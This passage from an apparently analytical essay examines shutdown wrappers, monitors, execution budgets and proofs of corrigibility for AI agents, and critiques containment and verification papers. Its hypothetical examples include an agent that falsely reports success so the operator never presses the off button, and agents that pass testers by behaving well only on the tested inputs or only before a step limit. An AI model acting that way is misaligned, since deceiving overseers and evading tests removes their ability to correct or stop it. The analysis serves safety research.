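A monitor that can only stop a program also can't make it finish anything. In another of Schneider's examples, once a customer has paid, the monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but the seller may then do nothing. Similarly, after the button is pressed, a monitor can prevent a program from doing anything except closing its files, but the program may still leave them open.

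Deadlines in seconds raise a further problem, because time keeps passing after a monitor stops a program. The monitor can enforce "the program halts within two seconds" by stopping the program, but it can't enforce "the program closes every file within two seconds", because a stopped program leaves its open files open past the deadline.

### Analysing, monitoring and rewriting

In 2006, Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, compared monitoring with two methods that act before the program runs. Static analysis accepts or rejects the program, and rewriting changes it. A rewriter R enforces a policy if, for every program M,

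$$R(M) \text{ obeys the policy}, \qquad\text{and}\qquad M \text{ obeys the policy} \;\Rightarrow\; R(M) \approx M,$$

where ≈ means that two programs behave equivalently, in a sense that one has to choose. The second condition prevents R from simply replacing every program with one that halts at once.

The first four rows of the table are examples from Hamlen and colleagues. The last three apply their definitions to the button, and only the original program's steps count towards the deadline.

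| Policy | Static analysis | Monitoring | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halts within 100 steps | yes | yes | yes |
| Never writes to the disk's boot sector | no | yes | yes |
| Behaves as if a secret file didn't exist | no | no | yes |
| Halts on at least one input | no | no | no |
| Halts within *k* steps of a press | no | yes | yes |
| No outside action after the press | no | yes | yes |
| Eventual shutdown | no | no | no |

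Static analysis can enforce exactly the decidable policies. A monitor waits for a violation and intervenes just before it happens, so it can enforce a policy only if violations are confirmable.

Rewriting can do more than monitoring, as the secret file example shows. The rewriter removes the file's name from every directory listing the program receives. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the rewriter doesn't need to identify them. A monitor would have to compare the run with one in which the file doesn't exist, and that comparison might never end. The set of policies that rewriting can enforce doesn't match any level of the arithmetic hierarchy. It includes some policies at level Π₂, but not "halts on at least one input", which is confirmable.

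Eventual shutdown is also at level Π₂, and rewriting can't enforce it if ≈ requires a program to leave the same saved data. To prove this, suppose a rewriter R could enforce it. We can then write a program *d* that takes the text of a program *x* as input and waits for a press. After the press, *d* simulates R(*x*) on input *x*, with the button pressed from the start, until the simulation halts. It then saves a number one higher than the number R(*x*) saved, or 1 if R(*x*) saved none, and halts.

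R(*x*) always halts after a press, so *d* has eventual shutdown, and R(*d*) must save the same number as *d*. But if *d* is given its own text and the button is pressed from the start, *d* saves one more than R(*d*). This is a contradiction, so R can't exist. Any wrapper that makes every program shut down must therefore change what some programs save, even though those programs would have shut down properly without it. The same argument shows that a total language can't express its own interpreter.

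### Execution budgets

A wrapper can also stop a program after a fixed amount of work, whether or not anyone presses a button. Ethereum, a network of computers that all run the same programs and keep the same records, does this with a budget called gas. Each instruction uses some gas, and whoever requests a transaction limits how much it may use. If the gas runs out, the network cancels the transaction's changes but keeps the fee. Nobody has to prove in advance that the program halts, or first run a check that could take as long as the program itself.

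When an Ethereum program exceeds its computation budget, the network stops it and cancels its changes, so the abrupt stop doesn't leave a half-finished transaction. This works because Ethereum programs change only records that the network itself controls. If the button program were stopped for exceeding a budget, an email it had already sent couldn't be cancelled.

A budget needs a reserve if the program has to clean up before it halts. Suppose, as before, that closing a file takes 20 steps and halting takes 2. The wrapper can set aside 2 steps at the start and another 20 whenever the program opens a file, and let only the clean-up routine use them. The clean-up then always has enough steps, even without a separate cap on the number of files. With a budget of a million steps, the program can't have more than 50,000 files open at once. But someone still has to prove that closing a file takes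 no more than 20 steps and that the clean-up doesn't open new ones.

### Abrupt and clean shutdown

Stopping at an arbitrary instruction can damage data. Suppose each task step takes 1,000 machine steps, adding a record to one file at step 400 and updating the record count, stored in another file, at step 700. Between these two writes, the count is wrong. If presses are equally likely at every point in the task step, a wrapper that stops the program immediately leaves the count wrong after about 30% of presses. The original button program never does this, because it finishes the task step before testing the button.

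Hamlen and colleagues point out that a monitor may have to undo a partly completed computation, whereas static analysis finds the problem before the computation starts. How much a monitor can repair depends on the actions involved. In *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, Khoury and Hallé (2018) sort actions by whether a monitor can block them, insert them, do both, or only observe them. A monitor that can insert actions can close any files the program left open. A monitor may be able to block an email, but it can't take back one that has already been sent. A monitor that can only observe can enforce only rules that no run could break.

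Correcting the number of records takes a clean-up routine written for this program, since closing its files leaves the number wrong. For example, the program could copy the old contents into a journal before each change, and the clean-up could restore them one entry at a time. The number of entries left to restore is then a ranking function for the clean-up.

A better wrapper gives the program time to shut down and stops it only if it is late. With a limit of 3,010 steps, counting only the program's own steps, the original button program always finishes in time, so the wrapper never intervenes. The wrapper stops the faulty versions at the limit, possibly leaving damaged files. It therefore guarantees that the program halts, but showing that the program halts cleanly still requires a proof about the clean-up. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) describes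 the general method of splitting a requirement into parts, enforcing those a monitor can enforce, and verifying the rest in advance.

The wrapper can reduce how much has to be proved. If it interrupts the task step and starts a separate clean-up routine, nobody has to prove that task steps return, and even a search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture can end cleanly. But the clean-up must then work from every state that can occur in the middle of a task step. With a fixed outer loop and task steps written in a total language, it only has to work from the states between steps.

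Stopping machinery abruptly can be dangerous. Lanotte and colleagues put a separate device between an industrial controller and the equipment. The device can block the controller's wrong commands and send correct ones if the controller fails to. They tested it on a simulated water-treatment plant whose controllers they had infected with five pieces of malware. A device like this could bring machinery to a safe state after the button is pressed, but someone would have to specify the right sequence of commands and prove that it ends.

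### What the wrapper doesn't reach

W stops only the instructions that it executes itself. Three kinds of activity can continue after it halts P:

- **Other processes:** the operating system has to keep track of every program that P starts outside W and stop them all.
- **Jobs on other machines:** W can't interrupt another machine's processor, and a message asking that machine to stop may not arrive.
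- **Physical actions already begun:** a heavy load that is already moving doesn't stop because the program does, and nobody can recall a parcel by halting the program that ordered it.

A budget that someone has to renew can help stop jobs on other machines. Suppose the other machine runs a job for only 60 seconds after each renewal, and the renewals end when someone presses the button. The job then stops within 60 seconds of the last renewal to arrive, even if the network has failed. But a long network failure will stop the job even if nobody has pressed the button.

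If nobody can stop an action once it has begun, the monitor has to intervene before it begins. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a service that lends a resource to a program and can't take it back. When the program signals that it has finished with the resource, the service lends it to another program. If the first program then uses it again, the monitor detects the violation too late to prevent it. Similarly, a wrapper that can't cancel a remote job after a press has to decide before the job starts whether to allow it.

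### Verifying the wrapper

The wrapper becomes part of the trusted base. According to Schneider, it must be able to stop the program and must receive every step that matters to the rule, and the program must not be able to change it. For W, whether these requirements hold depends on a few lines of code and the machine that runs them. One proof about W covers every P, whereas a proof about P has to change whenever P does.

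Such proofs are feasible. Cassar proves that his method turns rules written as certain logical formulas into monitors that always enforce those rules and don't alter runs that already obey them. In his dissertation, Hamlen presents a rewriter for Microsoft's .NET platform, with a formal proof that the code it produces obeys the policy.

A monitor on separate hardware might also fail, but Lanotte and colleagues argue that it only has to enforce one requirement, while the controller does the complicated work and receives the upgrades. Their device has no internet or USB connection, and nobody may reconfigure it while it is running.

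A proof about W doesn't cover programs that run outside it, so someone also has to verify that the machine starts every program under the wrapper, including any successor that an AI system writes. This is much harder than proving W's three lines correct, because it depends on the whole machine and everything connected to it.

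## What do these results show about AI agents built on neural networks?

In January 2021, six researchers argued that nobody can reliably contain a superintelligence, an AI system far more intelligent than any human, because that would require solving the halting problem. Their proof is correct, but it falls far short of ruling out safe AI, although some of the paper's wide press coverage suggested that it did.

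### Deciding harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, describe a superintelligent machine as a program R that reads an input D, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to its output. Containing it requires a procedure that blocks R when running it on D would harm humans and allows it otherwise. That procedure needs a function Harm(R, D) that always stops and gives the right answer. To show that no such function exists, they take any program T and input I and write:

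```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    HarmHumans()
```

`HarmHumans()` harms people and finishes in finite time. T has no connection to the outside world, so HaltHarm harms people exactly when T halts on I. Harm would therefore decide the halting problem. Program A, which runs M after the press and then halts, has the same structure as HaltHarm.

So no algorithm can predict harm for every program. To reach a conclusion about superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that R can simulate any Turing machine and that its language includes `HarmHumans()`.

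A month later, researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk objected to this step in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They accept the reduction but point out that it concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers choose which programs to build. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet we have a proof of Pythagoras' theorem. They add that a person with pencil and paper could also carry out any computation, and nobody concludes that people are unpredictable in principle. An AI system could be designed not to run arbitrary subroutines.

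Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the proposal to restrict the class of programs. They write that this "cannot be useful to the containment of superintelligence", because a machine able to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change needs a Turing-complete language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input.

The wrapper W is a counterexample to this reply. W is an interpreter that can run any program, so it meets the requirement of generality, but it still halts within 60 steps of a button press. If a system can simulate every Turing machine, some questions about it are undecidable, but not all.

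A monitor can even contain HaltHarm. It runs T for as long as T takes and blocks `HarmHumans()`, without predicting whether T will halt. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this because their controller has to decide before R runs. The difficulty for a monitor is that no computer has an instruction called `HarmHumans()`. An AI system would do harm through ordinary actions, such as sending emails or placing orders, and recognising which ones are dangerous is hard for reasons other than the halting problem.

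They are also wrong that any solution must simulate R. Interval analysis proves facts about every run of a loop without simulating any of them. Nor are they right that in practice we must accept some positive error rate when judging whether a machine is harmful. An analyser that may return "unknown" can avoid all false approvals if we let it reject some harmless programs.

Their last argument compares AI systems with busy beavers, the Turing machines of a given size that write the most symbols before halting. In 2021 it was still unknown whether about 40 five-state machines halt, so they thought it reasonable to assume that a system with vastly more states would be harder to judge. An online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case in 2024 with a proof checked by the Coq proof assistant. But size is a poor guide to how hard a particular program is to judge. The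 button program has far more than five states, and it is easy to prove that it halts when the button is pressed. The search for busy beavers is hard because it covers every machine of a given size, including those hardest to analyze.

CSER's researchers are too optimistic when they write that it takes deliberate effort to make a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle, and that engineers almost never need to think about whether their programs halt. One careless line about log files is enough to break the button program, and training can produce programs that wrongly pass a check without anyone intending it. The researchers do concede that AI systems may be unpredictable in practice, and call this a great potential source of risk.

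### Is containment a semantic property?

Alfonseca and colleagues also cite Rice's theorem, which they take to cover every non-trivial property of a Turing machine, including "display superintelligence". Fox (2024) objects in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that the theorem covers only properties of the function a machine computes. Intelligence probably isn't such a property. Fox argues that if ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, its answers might have been just as good, but people would have thought it less intelligent.

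Fox makes a similar argument about containment. A machine could write a secret on its tape, erase it, and then produce a harmless output. Anyone watching the tape would learn the secret, although the machine computes the same function as one that never wrote it. Fox grants that containment is undecidable if it depends only on outputs. But he defines a contained machine as one that leaks nothing in its output or while it runs, and concludes that nobody has shown whether this stricter property is decidable.

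Fox is right that Rice's theorem doesn't cover containment in his stricter sense, but this property is still undecidable. Suppose a program runs T on I, encoded so that the simulation never writes anything secret, and then prints a secret. The program is contained in Fox's sense exactly when T never halts on I. This direct reduction works whether or not the property is semantic, and Alfonseca and colleagues used a direct reduction for their main theorem. Rice's theorem doesn't cover shutdown within a deadline either, but program C shows that it is also undecidable.

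A similar trick probably works for intelligence. A program could answer questions well while simulating M in the background, then answer "no" to everything once M has halted. Under any definition of intelligence that rules out programs that eventually do this, the program is intelligent exactly when M never halts.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita makes the most ambitious version of the argument. He holds that any system expressive enough to be a general intelligence, meaning Turing-complete and able to modify itself without restriction, cannot be certified as safe because of that expressiveness. His new result concerns whether a safe system stays safe after a change.

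He represents self-modification by a function Φ that takes the text of a program and returns the text of its next version. Let P be a safety property, and suppose that a program that runs forever on every input lacks P both before and after Φ changes it. Suppose also that Φ turns at least one program with P into a program without it, and that if two programs compute the same function, their next versions also compute the same function as each other. Then no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether Φ leaves its safety status unchanged. The proof, which is sound, applies Rice's theorem to the property "has the same status before and after".

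From this he concludes that no algorithm, given a program known to be safe, can decide whether the next version will be safe too. That doesn't follow, and his own illustration is a counterexample. In it, P is "halts on every input", and Φ keeps the program's answer for the input 0 but makes it run forever on every other input. Φ therefore removes P from every program that has it, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is always right. The undecidability in the theorem comes from not knowing whether the original program was safe.

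With the fixed outer loop around a `step` function in a total language, an agent may keep replacing `step` with functions that compute something new, and every version will still halt when the button is pressed. This contradicts another of Gumbau Mezquita's conclusions, that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have its safety certified for good. He accepts that limiting the permitted changes avoids his theorem but sacrifices some capacity for self-improvement. For shutdown the loss is modest, because the agent only has to leave five lines unchanged and write the rest in a form the compiler accepts.

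His argument about supervision has a similar gap. He argues that if a second AI system checks the first and a third checks the second, each supervisor must be at least as general as the system below it, because a system can always evade a weaker supervisor. Each supervisor therefore has the same problem, he concludes, and the chain never ends in a certified system. But he defines a weaker supervisor as a tester, one whose verdict depends only on how the system behaves on a limited set of inputs. A compiler that enforces structural recursion reads the code instead, and its verdict covers infinitely many inputs. A proof checker, likewise, would be just as reliable if a superintelligence wrote the proofs.

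His result holds for testers and is easy to prove. Suppose that at each stage the tester tries a finite set of inputs that the system can work out in advance. A system that behaves well on exactly those inputs and badly on all the others passes every time, however often the tester adds new ones. This matters for neural networks because we rely mostly on tests to check them.

### A network inside a loop

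One pass through a neural network always ends, as noted earlier, and only the loop around the network can run forever. What the network computes in a pass depends on its weights, millions or billions of numbers that training has set and that normally stay fixed in a deployed model. A typical agent looks something like this:

```
1  repeat forever:
2      if pressed():
3          cleanup()
4          halt
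5      reply = model(history)
6      result = run_tool(reply)
7      add reply and result to history
```

The model reads the history of the task and writes a reply, which may request a web search or contain a program to run. Line 6 carries out the instructions in the reply. Any endless computation has to come from the outer loop, the clean-up or line 6, where the model's program may never halt.

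Suppose the model takes at most 20 milliseconds to produce each token and may produce at most 5,000 tokens per reply. Line 5 then takes at most 100 seconds. (The limit on time per token requires a limit on the length of the history, which models have anyway.) Suppose also that `run_tool` stops every tool after 60 seconds, as a wrapper can, and that the clean-up takes at most 10. If the press comes just after the button test, the agent halts within

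$$100 + 60 + 10 = 170$$

seconds, plus a moment for line 7 and the next test. Testing the button after every token, and letting it interrupt tools, would reduce most of that wait.

This proof uses no facts about the weights. If someone replaced every weight with a random number, the agent would write gibberish but still halt within 170 seconds. The proof is practical because it covers a few lines of ordinary code and still holds after any retraining of the model. It makes the usual assumptions that tools can't alter the loop or leave other programs running, and that if the model runs on a remote server, the loop stops waiting for a reply after 100 seconds.

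The proof therefore also shows nothing about what the agent does before the button is pressed, because that behavior depends on the network's weights and the code does not describe it.

A model that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. Because that number is finite, any precise question about a single pass through the model is decidable in principle, so undecidability isn't the obstacle to proving things about the weights. Gumbau Mezquita counts a system as narrow, and so verifiable, if it works within a decidable theory, such as the theory of the real numbers with addition and multiplication. By this standard, one pass through a network built only from additions, multiplications and comparisons is narrow, however capable the agent around it may be.

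An exhaustive search of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ inputs is infeasible, although cleverer methods might avoid it. Stating the property to be verified seems harder. "The reply contains no more than 5,000 tokens" is easy to state as a condition on the output, but "the reply doesn't discourage the operator from pressing the button" is not, because whether it is true depends on the operator.

### Halting when asked and leaving the button alone

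Following Soares and colleagues, Nayebi separates the requirement that the agent shut down when someone presses the button from the requirement that it not stop people from pressing it. A proof that an agent meets the first requirement doesn't show whether it meets the second.

Suppose an operator will press the button on Friday if an agent reports serious errors in its work. Agents X and Y run the same seven lines of code with different weights, and each has made twelve serious errors. X reports all twelve, so the operator presses the button and X halts within 170 seconds. Y reports that everything went well, so the operator leaves it running. The proof about the loop is valid for both agents, so Y would also have halted within 170 seconds if the operator had pressed the button.

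Even an agent that prevents every press of the button satisfies the formula for eventual shutdown, AG(pressed ⇒ AF halted). If nobody presses the button, "pressed" is never true, so the formula holds whatever the agent does.

Some interference is easy to forbid because a monitor can recognise it, such as writing to the button's memory or changing who has access to the control panel. But Y influenced the operator through its report. The agent needs to send reports to do its work, so a rule that blocked them would make it useless.

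Nayebi's approach is to put the second requirement into the agent's goals. His agent maximises a weighted sum of five scores:

$$U = \alpha_1U_1 + \alpha_2U_2 + \alpha_3U_3 + \alpha_4U_4 + \alpha_5U_5, \qquad \alpha_1 > \alpha_2 > \dots > \alpha_5 > 0.$$

In descending order of weight, the scores reward waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The gaps between the weights are large enough that success at the task can't make up for disabling the switch or telling a lie. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, an agent that maximises U exactly always waits for approval, leaves the switch working and says only true things. Y's false report would have lowered U by more than success at any task could have raised it.

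Real agents learn such scores imperfectly and plan imperfectly. For a game of T rounds, he proves a bound of the form

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le \varepsilon\, C\,\bigl(1 + \gamma^{-1} + \gamma^{-2} + \dots + \gamma^{-(T-1)}\bigr),$$

where ε measures the errors, C depends on the gaps between the weights, and γ, which is below 1, is the factor by which the agent discounts each later round. The bound gets worse quickly. With γ = 0.5 and 20 rounds, the bracket is 1,048,575, so if C is 1, keeping the risk of failure below 1% requires ε to be about one in a hundred million. The true risk may be much lower than the bound, but the theorem doesn't show that it is.

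The larger assumption is that the agent maximises U, or nearly does. A theorem about such an agent applies to a trained network only if training has given the network these goals, which is hard to check from the weights. In the 2025 paper, Nayebi called the framework implementable and suggested ways to measure each score in current language models. In the workshop version of January 2026, Nayebi instead calls it a complete formal solution within the off-switch game, and says the results "do not constitute a turn-key solution for current LLMs". The later description seems better.

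### Agents that someone has altered

Even an agent with the right goals could lose them if an attacker rewrote its code. Nayebi therefore asks whether an algorithm could inspect any agent and its environment and decide whether the agent has some chance of ever violating corrigibility. He proves that no algorithm can, using the same reduction as HaltHarm but with a forbidden action in place of `HarmHumans()`.

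These results are a good reason not to rely on inspecting altered agents. An agent's owner can usually do better by comparing its files byte by byte with a saved copy of the approved code and weights, and refusing to run anything that differs. This also rejects harmless alterations, but the owner loses nothing because they still have the approved copy.

Nayebi extends the result to scalable oversight, a family of methods in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems, for example by debating each other in front of a judge. He models the overseer as an oracle and proves that the question stays undecidable, but he gives the agents access to the same oracle. An overseer that could answer every halting question could decide the question for ordinary agents, so the barrier depends on the agents having that power too. He also places the set of agents that can go wrong at a Π level of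 the arithmetical hierarchy, but the formula in his proof describes the agents that never go wrong. For ordinary agents, this correction means that a long enough search can confirm every violation, as it can for a missed deadline.

He sees three ways forward: restrict the agents to a class for which the question is decidable, accept statistical guarantees, or rely on layers of detection and response. He thinks people are unlikely to accept the restriction, so he limits the question to a finite horizon of H steps. He claims that a fast randomised test can decide whether the probability of a violation within H steps is exactly 0, even if the verifier sees only results with noise added to protect users' privacy.

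The proof doesn't support this. The test runs the agent many times and outputs "safe" if violations appear to occur in fewer than a quarter of the runs. An agent that violates corrigibility in 10% of runs would therefore normally pass.

Lowering the threshold wouldn't make the claim true. An agent could toss 50 coins, use the results as the values of 50 variables in a Boolean formula, and misbehave only if the formula comes out true. If only one combination of values makes it true, the agent misbehaves in about one run in 10¹⁵. Deciding whether the probability of misbehavior is exactly 0 means deciding whether the formula has a solution, which is the problem SAT solvers work on. A test that was fast and reliable for all such agents would solve every problem of this kind quickly, which few computer scientists believe is possible.

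Sampling can put a limit on how often an agent is likely to go wrong, which is weaker than a proof. If an agent goes wrong in at least 1% of runs, the chance of seeing 299 clean runs in a row is below 5%. Ruling out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence takes about three million clean runs. These figures hold only if the agent can't distinguish the tests from real use, and they cover only the first H steps. An agent built like program C can behave perfectly until step H and ignore its button from then on.

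### Proofs about the physical world

Proving that an agent won't discourage people from pressing the button would require a mathematical description of those people and their surroundings. Some researchers want to extend proof in this direction. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that proof is the only reliable way to control AI systems more capable than their makers, because even a superintelligence can't prove something false. A powerful AI system could find the proofs, and a small trusted program could check them. They also suggested using AI to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. If that worked, people could verify the learned behaviour along with the loop around it.

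David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues gave the approach a general form with three parts in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee may be probabilistic, such as a limit on the chance of harm.

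Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) criticizes the world model. He argues that a proof is about symbols and applies to physical things only as far as the symbols describe them accurately. The dangers that worry people most involve human bodies, minds and societies, and nobody has a good enough model of these or could measure the starting conditions precisely enough to use one. The recipient of a proof also cannot confirm that a machine matches its description without inspecting the machine.

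For a shutdown button, the strength of this objection depends on how much of the world the proof has to include. Engineers have good models of wires, relays and processors and can measure how often each fails, and an inspector can check that the wire is connected. A proof that a press cuts the power within a second would therefore rest on testable assumptions. Proving that agent Y won't mislead its operator, however, would require a model of what the operator believes after reading a report. A cautious model can allow for a wide range of reactions, as interval analysis allows for a range of values, but if it allows for every possible reaction, almost no report will count as safe.

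Most work from 2025 and 2026 has stayed on the software side of this line. Melo and colleagues proposed building AI systems only from parts that are sure to halt, and L3M restricts the programs that agents may add to their tools, so Nayebi may have been too quick to assume that nobody would accept such limits. Gumbau Mezquita points out that if a system needs a proof before every action, it can't take safe actions whose proofs are too long.

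Dickson also doubted that strong proofs would become practical soon enough to matter. For software, that doubt now looks wrong, since AI systems write proofs about real code in large numbers. Claude's proofs about 123 libraries, for instance, assume a model of a RISC-V processor, and engineers can compare that model with the chip. This progress doesn't answer his objection to world models, because a faster prover doesn't make a description of the operator more accurate.
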